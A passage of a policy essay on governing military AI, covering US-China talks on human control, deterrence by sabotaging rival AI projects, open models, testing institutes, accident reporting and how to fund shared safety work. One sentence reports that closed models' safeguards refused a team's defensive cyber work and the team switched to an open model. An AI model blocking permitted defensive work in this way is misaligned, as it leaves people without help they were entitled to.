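This is strong evidence that a voluntary text can't stop a government from leaving. It is weaker evidence about the other endorsers, many of whom don't object to the principles and lack only the staff to apply them. It also doesn't show that a treaty would have done better, since states can leave treaties too, though they usually have to give notice and explain why.

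Better evidence would compare what armies did before and after their states signed, or compare signers with similar states that stayed out. Monitoring of a declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, which opened for endorsement in November 2022, provides some of this evidence. Explosive Weapons Monitor (2025) surveys the endorsing states about the steps they have taken at home and reports the answers by subject. Because the states describe their own efforts, the survey can show whether an army has a new policy but not whether it shells towns and cities less. UNIDIR has published a summary of national policies on military AI, drawn from regional consultations, but it doesn't show which policies exist because of REAIM.

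Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to take over the practical work that the United States has dropped, because they think armed forces are adopting AI anyway and want to learn how to use it safely. This would do more for armed forces that lack safety methods than for those unwilling to use them. No fourth summit had been announced when the third ended, but RSIS adds that any such summit should focus on carrying out the existing texts rather than writing another. The 45 endorsing states could begin by publishing, for each kind of AI system they buy, which tests it must pass and who can refuse to approve it.

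## Must every state take part, or can a few supply most of the safety?

Forty-five states have endorsed the A Coruña text, but not the United States or China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. A deal between those two alone would leave out every other army. Some people think a single leading state could supply most of the safety the world needs. Others would rely on the United States and China together, and still others argue that cheap drones and downloadable models have made every state matter.

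### Can one leading state do it alone?

A state that leads in AI can discover safety methods that others copy, and it can slow down to take precautions without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead would leave time to solve safety problems, while a lead of a couple of months would not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

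Anthropic, a leading AI developer, recently used its position this way. On 7 April 2026 it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) puts the number at 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. When one of them fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so a lead of that kind gives defenders about half a year to make repairs.

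But the same lead alarmed Beijing. The programme included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as hype or a pretext, then began to worry that an American company might build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone and transport networks exposed. A rival may therefore have reason to speed up when the leader is far enough ahead to relax.

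The dispute over chips shows how hard it is to measure this effect. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and thinks they need not prevent cooperation on safety. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that restrictions speed up China's effort to make its own chips. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips, and China wanted to be self-sufficient anyway. Still, Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows them to buy. Bessent says this is because China is building its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. Controls may well slow China's AI companies now while making its government more determined to catch up.

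A leading state also uses up its lead as it spends time on safety. Suppose State A is six months ahead and adds a month of testing to each new system before starting on the next, while State B adds none. After six systems they are level, and A must either drop the extra testing or fall behind. In May, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* put the American lead at months, not years. That allows some extra care, but race models suggest that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when leads are small.

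One state can therefore supply safety discoveries to the rest of the world and be careful for a while, but it can't make another army use what it discovers. A lead in AI also doesn't oblige a government to be careful. Trump's June memorandum, for example, told the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons sooner.

### Why two states might be enough

The United States and China together accounted for nearly half of world military spending in 2024, with China's share at about 12 per cent, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The two countries also have most of the advanced AI, and they would be among the main victims of a war between them or a failure of their most powerful systems.

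Suppose two states can each take a precaution. A state that takes it loses 1 unit, while each of the two gains 0.6 and all other countries combined gain 1.8. Neither will take it alone. If both do, each loses 1 and gains 1.2, so a deal is worthwhile even if nobody else contributes. Each can also threaten to stop if the other cheats, which works best between two states. The pair would still do too little, because they would ignore the benefit to everyone else. If each of them gained only 0.4 from a precaution, they would drop it, even though it would still be worth 2.6 to the world.

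This makes a bilateral deal look attractive, particularly after the trouble consensus caused in Geneva. But the two governments still have to agree on one, and so far they have mostly made announcements.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI, particularly its military uses, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor result on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation shifted to politics and trade.

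That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping both said that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side had already decided on this policy for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, neither country's restraint depends on the other's, which makes the promise more durable, but the statement probably changed little in either country's plans.

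After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI. CSIS noted at the time that Washington had issued no similar statement. Four months later, a headline on *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) summed up the result as no signatures and no chips shipped.

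Before Xi visited Washington for a summit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described their meeting as the first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On the morning of the leaders' talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. According to the Chinese account of those talks, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control" and Trump said that the two countries should cooperate more.

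Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another round due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it AI.

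Another result of the September visit may matter more to soldiers. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If a drone strays towards a warship, officers on the two sides will need to reach each other within minutes, and a channel that runs through finance ministries may be too slow.

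Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention weapons. Trump warned during the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

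The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

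Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the promise unclear. He began with "any military decisions", which would cover every shot by every drone. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Under the narrower wording, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. A human could also be "involved" without making the decision. American and Chinese commanders could probably keep the narrower promise without changing what they do.

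| Meeting | What both governments announced | What only one side said or reported |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| **May 2026** | Talks on AI, which only China announced formally at first | Bessent: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| **September 2026** | A dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications | China: a memorandum between the armed forces, still to be signed |
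| **November 2026** | Nothing on military AI | Bessent: humans in military decisions. China: AI under human control |

The leaders had a good opportunity in Shenzhen to put a commitment on AI in writing. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined them that day, and the three issued a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. None of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats the 2024 promise about human control or mentions AI.

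### Should the two bargain or just compare notes?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to lead to what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action rather than arms control. Each country would take the precautions it considers wise and tell the other about them. Their proposed agenda covers cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage essential services. It leaves out chip exports and China's policy of releasing models openly, because either subject could wreck the talks.

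Others would ask for more. McGuire wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to set red lines on several dangers, including military escalation by autonomous systems.

Parallel action is a sensible way to exchange test methods, and it could improve early-warning software if both armies want fewer false alarms and one knows more about preventing them. It cannot supply a precaution that each side would take only if the other did. In the example where a precaution costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each country, neither government will plan to take it if the two only describe their plans to each other. MacCarthy and Schonander accept something close to this limit, since they think red lines can come only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They may be right about the order, but until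 then the dialogue will do little for the parts of military AI safety that require restraint.

### Deterrence instead of agreement

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They doubt that rivals would keep a promise not to develop the most powerful AI, because nobody could reliably check or enforce it. They also reject an all-out American project to develop such AI first, because China would see the project as a threat to its survival and try to stop it.

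Hendrycks and colleagues propose to rely on a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state that makes a bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly interfere with the model's training, then attack power stations and cooling systems through the internet, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. They think this threat already exists. To make it less dangerous, they suggest building data centres far from cities, making clear which projects would provoke an attack, and letting rivals inspect some of each other's work.

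Suppose that State A's project would do State B 50 units of harm if it succeeded, and that sabotaging it would bring B 5 units of harm, including any retaliation by A. B expects to gain from sabotage if it thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If A expects sabotage, it has little reason to start the project. The result is mutual restraint without a treaty or any need for the states to trust each other's word.

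Nobody can measure that 10 per cent. If A's real chance is 5 per cent and B's spies estimate 12, B attacks a project that it would have been better to leave alone. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short online essay, starts from the same problem, arguing that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes militarily decisive only afterwards, so frightened states may strike too early, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. It proposes a shared AI programme under joint oversight. But states that can't trust each other to hold back would have just as much trouble trusting each other inside a joint laboratory, and the essay does not explain how they would overcome this.

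In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A state with well-hidden nuclear missiles can wait, because it can retaliate even after an attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the project is finished, which rewards striking early and working in secret. The rival might also spread its training over many sites, or recover from the damage within months.

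Defenders can reply that very large data centres are hard to hide, and that even an uncertain threat can discourage an expensive project. This is a fair answer, but it also weakens their case against agreements. If B can see A's project well enough to sabotage it at the right moment, B can probably also detect many violations of a treaty. The advantage of sabotage over inspection is that it doesn't require A's consent.

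Deterrence of this kind would do little to make ordinary military AI safer. A threat to attack data centres does not make a targeting system more accurate, and no state would risk a war to stop a rival from updating its drones. Deterrence could even make accidents harder to manage. Once two states are known to plant faults in each other's computers, each will suspect sabotage when one of its own systems fails. They would then have to use the planned incident channel for denials as well as warnings, and neither would have much reason to believe the other.

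### Do cheap drones and open models make every state matter?

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Almost all of China's models are open in this way, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. If American models lead Chinese ones by only months, as CSIS estimated in May, the best downloadable models are probably only months behind the best closed ones. Companies hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so downloadable models may be further behind the strongest models that exist.

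A limit that the leading closed developers accept may therefore delay others by only a few months before they can get similar abilities without it. An army that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to supply can download a slightly older model instead, without permission from the US government. It will still need chips to run the model, and data and engineers to connect it to weapons, so small armies will lag further behind.

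The spread of models also spreads the means of defence. Clément Delangue, head of the open-model host Hugging Face, described an example to the UN Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, when Delangue's team tried to use closed American models against a cyberattack, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they turned to an open Chinese model. A single case can't show whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, but it counts against treating every release as a loss for safety.

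Because so many open models are Chinese, a deal between the United States and China could in principle cover much of the supply. Chinese companies and some other countries would probably resist it. In July China launched an organisation for AI cooperation with 29 countries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries that depend on free models would have reason to see a US-Chinese limit on releases as such an instrument. The limit also wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

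Drones have spread even further. A small attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine, which had a small drone industry before 2022, made more than a million drones in 2024. On 1 June 2025 it used 117 drones hidden in lorries to attack air bases deep inside Russia, and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A month earlier India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, sent drones against each other during four days of fighting. A promise between the United States and China would not have covered either case.

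Even with these examples, some states matter more than others. Most drone attacks endanger people on one battlefield, but the danger is wider when the target is a nuclear force or when both armies are backed by nuclear weapons. The supply of drone parts is also more concentrated than the use of drones. Many drone makers buy Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, which gives Beijing some influence over armies that would never sign a treaty with it. That influence is limited, because both Russia and Ukraine have kept finding parts. American controls on advanced AI chips would have even less effect, because most drones don't need such chips.

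### What two states could secure

The United States and China could greatly reduce, by themselves, a danger that comes mainly from their own forces or from the largest AI projects. They have much less influence over a danger that any competent army or group of engineers can create.

| Part of military AI safety | What the two could secure | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance of accidental escalation** | Most of the risk of a clash between their own forces | Clashes between other states, such as India and Pakistan |
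| **Human control of nuclear weapons** | Their own arsenals | Russia and six other nuclear-armed states |
| **Control over the most advanced systems** | Most of it for now, if the deal covered companies and open releases | Later developers elsewhere, and models already downloaded |
| **Prevention of theft** | Better protection at the leading laboratories | Groups that can use an open model and need not steal one |
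| **Testing methods** | Nearly everything, since one willing publisher is enough | Armies that choose not to test |
| **Limits on cheap autonomous weapons** | Their own use, and some exports | Weapons that other states make for themselves |
| **Protection of civilians** | Care in their own wars | Everyone else's wars |

A two-state deal could achieve the most by controlling the most advanced systems, but the current talks are not aimed at that. Trump does not want to regulate the technology, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise against raising open releases. An agreement to avoid accidents at sea or in the air looks more likely, because both militaries would benefit and neither would have to reveal its software.

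The promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is the one that most needs a third country to join. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Trump wants its replacement to include China. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Beijing is reluctant because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. China's objection to numerical limits does not apply to the promise about human decisions, which would not reduce any country's arsenal. The three governments could add that promise to their planned dialogue on nuclear risks, or Trump and Xi could begin by putting the Shenzhen agreement in writing when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

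## Which institutions could pay for safety and spread it?

Even when governments make promises to each other, someone still has to fund safety research, test AI systems, collect accident reports, and help states that can't meet a minimum standard by themselves. Each state would like another to pay for these tasks, so Blomquist and colleagues see a case for shared institutions as well as public money. Several bodies already do some of this work for civilian AI, but few are allowed to deal with military AI, and none can make an army cooperate.

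### Joint research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The Project would have its own engineers and computing power, and would recruit leading researchers to study how to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. AI companies would give it access to their models under negotiated agreements. Companies and universities could help run it, because they have much of the expertise.

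The proposal partly addresses free-riding by offering member states a club good as well as a public good. Any state could use the Project's published safety findings without paying, but only members could share ownership of its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

Ho and colleagues see two main difficulties with the Project. First, safety researchers may do their best work next to the people who build the newest models, and a separate project could draw them and their expertise away from the companies. Researchers could avoid this by holding posts at both. Second, anyone who can study a model closely may be able to copy it. Some research, such as designing tests, requires only questioning the model and reading its answers. Research into a model's inner workings requires its weights, but can often use an older and less sensitive model. Ho and colleagues leave open whether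 the Project would be the best use of scarce researchers.

Access to military systems would be much harder to arrange. An army won't give its targeting software to a laboratory whose staff come from rival states. But the Project could study the general-purpose models that armies adapt. For example, it might publish a way to detect when a model is relying on outdated information, which would help any army that wants to avoid another strike like the one in Minab.

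Allies can share more with each other. The European Defence Fund has more than €7 billion for joint military research and development in 2021–27. Its rules bar funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. The EU could also require each project to spend part of its grant on safety testing, although the results would probably stay within the alliance.

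### Who could test the systems?

Government AI institutes are the most obvious candidates. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 (the network's *Mission Statement*, 2024). Britain coordinates the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its members have since met in Seoul to work on common methods for evaluating AI (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

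Common testing methods would help armies too. If a system that recognises ambulances makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If two allies agree on the number and type of trials, each can rely on the other's results without repeating the trials.

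The institutes have some links with defence. In November 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce with the Defense Department and other agencies to test AI models for national security risks. But testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is different from testing whether an army's own system is fit for use. No army has to submit its systems to the network, and China was not a founder, so the network is better placed to improve testing among friendly states than to reassure rivals.

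### Where AI law stops

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they summarize the evidence, without recommending policies, and present their summary at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and others. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain".

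Two of the main legal texts on AI have similar exclusions, while the Assembly's first resolution on military AI has the opposite one.

| Text | Subject | Treatment of military AI |
|---|---|---|
| **UN resolution, August 2025** | Scientific panel and global dialogue | Excludes it |
| **EU AI Act, 2024** | Safety rules for AI in the European Union | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
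| **Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024** | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Excludes national defence |
| **UN resolution, December 2024** | AI in the military domain | Covers it, but excludes civilian AI |

EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The preamble to the AI Act adds that international law is the more suitable way to regulate AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was founded in 1949 and has never had authority over national defence.

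These divisions fit badly with general-purpose models, which companies sell to both civilian and military customers. A company that sells a model in Europe has duties under the AI Act, and an army that buys the same model benefits from any extra care the company takes. But the Act does not cover a version adapted only for choosing targets. The UN panel could report that models often give confident answers from old data, but it couldn't examine what happens when an army uses those answers to plan an attack. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) urges states to look carefully at this blurred line between civilian and military AI.

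Removing the exclusions might do more harm than good. Governments often accept common rules because their armed forces are exempt. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basis of international aviation law, applies only to civil aircraft, yet it has helped make flying much safer. Even the UN's role in civilian AI is controversial. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft affirming that role by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A separate body for military AI would put less at risk than removing the exclusions. If governments want the panel to cover military uses, they could raise this when the Assembly reviews the panel's work in the session beginning in September 2027.

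### What the UN has done about military AI

The UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI in December 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirmed that international law applies to every stage of a military AI system's life, from design to retirement, and called on states to share good practices with developing countries. Both this help and funding for the UN's own work on the subject were voluntary.

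The Assembly also requested a report from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who published it in June 2025. States wanted to continue discussions but disagreed about their purpose and the forum for them. Some preferred a binding framework, while others saw no need for new law. Several proposed a working group open to every state, but others considered a new UN process inappropriate at that stage. Guterres recommended steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process".

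Klare reports that the options discussed at the Assembly's informal talks in June 2026 ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed on little except the value of further consultations. The "structured dialogue" that an Assembly committee backed in October 2026 will continue the discussion, but it isn't a testing centre or a research fund.

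UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, comes closer to doing the practical work. In June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, whose work includes research, training and practical guidance, according to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026). The centre covers military AI, which the scientific panel does not. Its director, Robin Geiss, said it had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October it started a forum for governments, companies and researchers, though Geiss was vague about what it would do.

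The United States and Russia voted against the UN talks on military AI but contributed to this centre. They probably found the centre easier to support because a research institute can't set rules for their armies. That makes it well suited to developing test methods that anyone can use, but poorly suited to enforcing limits.

### Reporting accidents

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

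In 1976 the US aviation regulator created a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. The regulator pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the body that can punish them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. It has received more than two million reports.

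Nuclear power companies also spread safety by reviewing one another's plants. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Teams from other companies visit each plant, watch how the staff work and tell the managers what to improve. The association keeps the reviews confidential, which makes managers more willing to be frank but prevents the public from checking whether the managers act on the advice. The companies help one another because a serious accident at any plant could turn voters against all of them.

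Armed forces already do something similar internally. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually holds one confidential investigation to find the cause and another whose report it can publish. It would be much less willing to share the confidential findings with a rival, which could use them to fool American weapons. An airline gains nothing from knowing how to confuse a competitor's autopilot. Officers may also fear that a report will be used to prosecute them, but a confidential system shouldn't protect them from that. NASA's system gives no protection for crimes or accidents, and a strike like the one in Minab calls for a public investigation.

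Peer review is most likely to work among allies, who share an interest in avoiding friendly fire. A NATO team could observe how another member tests its air-defence software and report only to that member's commanders. Members could then share the general lesson, for example that crews trust a computer too readily when they have less than a minute to decide, without revealing how a particular radar works.

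Rivals might share information about accidents that could look like attacks. The American and Russian governments did so at the end of 1999, when they worried that computers unable to handle the date 2000 might produce false missile warnings. Russian officers spent several weeks at an air force base in Colorado, watching American warning data alongside American officers. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because they could not settle who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage.

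### Buying safety in a rival's arsenal

In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Two American senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid for safer transport and storage and cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines.

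By 2012 the Pentagon had spent roughly $8 billion on the programme and counted more than 7,600 deactivated warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles and 33 destroyed missile submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. The spending comes to about $1 million per deactivated warhead, but that figure is a poor measure of value because the money also paid for other things, such as destroying chemical weapons, and Russia would have retired many of the warheads anyway under its arms treaties with the United States.

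The United States had a selfish reason to pay, since a stolen warhead could have destroyed an American city. It gained enough to act alone, which in Olson's terms made the states that benefited a privileged group. Russia accepted because it was short of money and had already promised to destroy many of the weapons. Congress accepted partly because Russia received mostly equipment and services instead of cash, and much of the work went to American companies. The law also required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to conditions such as not modernising its forces beyond its legitimate defence needs. That condition was meant to keep Russia from spending the money it saved on new weapons, although such a promise is hard to check.

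The programme wasted some of its money. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. Secrecy also limited the programme. Russia let Americans watch it destroy missiles and submarines but kept them out of the plants where it dismantled warheads.

In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the agreement on the existing terms. It was richer by then and no longer wanted to look like a country that needed aid. It also objected to rules that protected American contractors from almost all liability for accidents, and worried about revealing secrets. A narrower agreement replaced the old one in 2013 and ended American help with dismantling missiles and bombers. Relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that December Russia told the United States it would end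 most of their remaining joint work on guarding nuclear materials.

A similar programme for military AI would have less to pay for. In the 1990s Russia had old weapons it wanted to scrap, and satellites could confirm that a bomber had been dismantled. Armies want to keep their AI systems, and nobody can be sure that a state which deletes a model has no other copy. A donor could still pay for physical safeguards, such as stronger security at a data centre or a second type of sensor for missile warning. China can afford these itself and would be unlikely to let American contractors install them. Such a programme would therefore suit poorer states, or a nuclear-armed state whose government is collapsing, better than today's main rivals.

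Poorer states may also need help with ordinary tasks such as writing rules, training operators and reviewing contracts. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) covers the technical, legal and political questions governments should consider when planning how to use AI in defence. Such advice costs little and reveals no secrets, but an army also needs people and equipment to test what it buys. Neighbours that would suffer from its accidents have a reason to help pay for the testing.

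### Who should pay?

Suppose a centre for testing early-warning software costs 12 a year and is worth 9 to State A, 5 to State B and 2 to State C. The total benefit is 16, so the centre is worth having, but no state would pay for it alone. A smaller budget would reduce the benefits proportionately. The table compares four ways to share the cost.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Net gain for A, B and C |
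|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5, 1, −2 |
| **Fixed assessment by income (60, 30 and 10 per cent)** | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.8, 1.4, 0.8 |
| **Matching grant: A adds 2 for every 1 from another state** | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
| **Payment by risk created (30, 60 and 10 per cent)** | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 5.4, −2.2, 0.8 |

Under equal shares C would refuse to join. The fixed assessment leaves all three better off, but each would still prefer the others to pay. The UN's regular budget works roughly this way. Shares depend mainly on national income, and no state is assessed more than 22 per cent. A state that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, which is a weak penalty. Late payments have already affected talks on military AI, when the CCW's new expert group on autonomous weapons cancelled its first meeting in August 2017 because several states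 had not paid their share.

A matching grant makes contributing more attractive. If A adds 2 for every 1 that B pays, the resulting 3 of spending is worth 1.25 to B, so B gains by contributing. The same spending is worth only 0.5 to C, so C still free-rides. To change that, A would have to add at least 5 for every 1 from C, which would leave A worse off than letting C use the centre for free. The leading industrial countries tried a form of matching in 2002, when the United States pledged $10 billion over ten years to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials, mainly in Russia, and the others agreed to raise up to another $10 billion.

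Making those who create the risk pay seems fairest, and it can encourage them to be more careful if reducing the risk lowers their payments. This works for oil spills, where an international fund charges companies according to how much oil they receive by sea. But the risk from an army's software is harder to measure than tonnes of oil, and no court can make a great power pay. In the example, B creates most of the risk and would lose 2.2 by joining, so it would stay out. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the potential victim instead paid the state that held the weapons.

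The UN has mostly relied on voluntary contributions. The scientific panel and the dialogue depend on these and on the UN's existing resources, so their work can shrink when a few donors lose interest. If one of the five powers that already fund UNIDIR's centre offered to match contributions from the others, they would have more reason to contribute. The money could first pay for tests for false alarms in early-warning software, since all five would benefit from using these tests.
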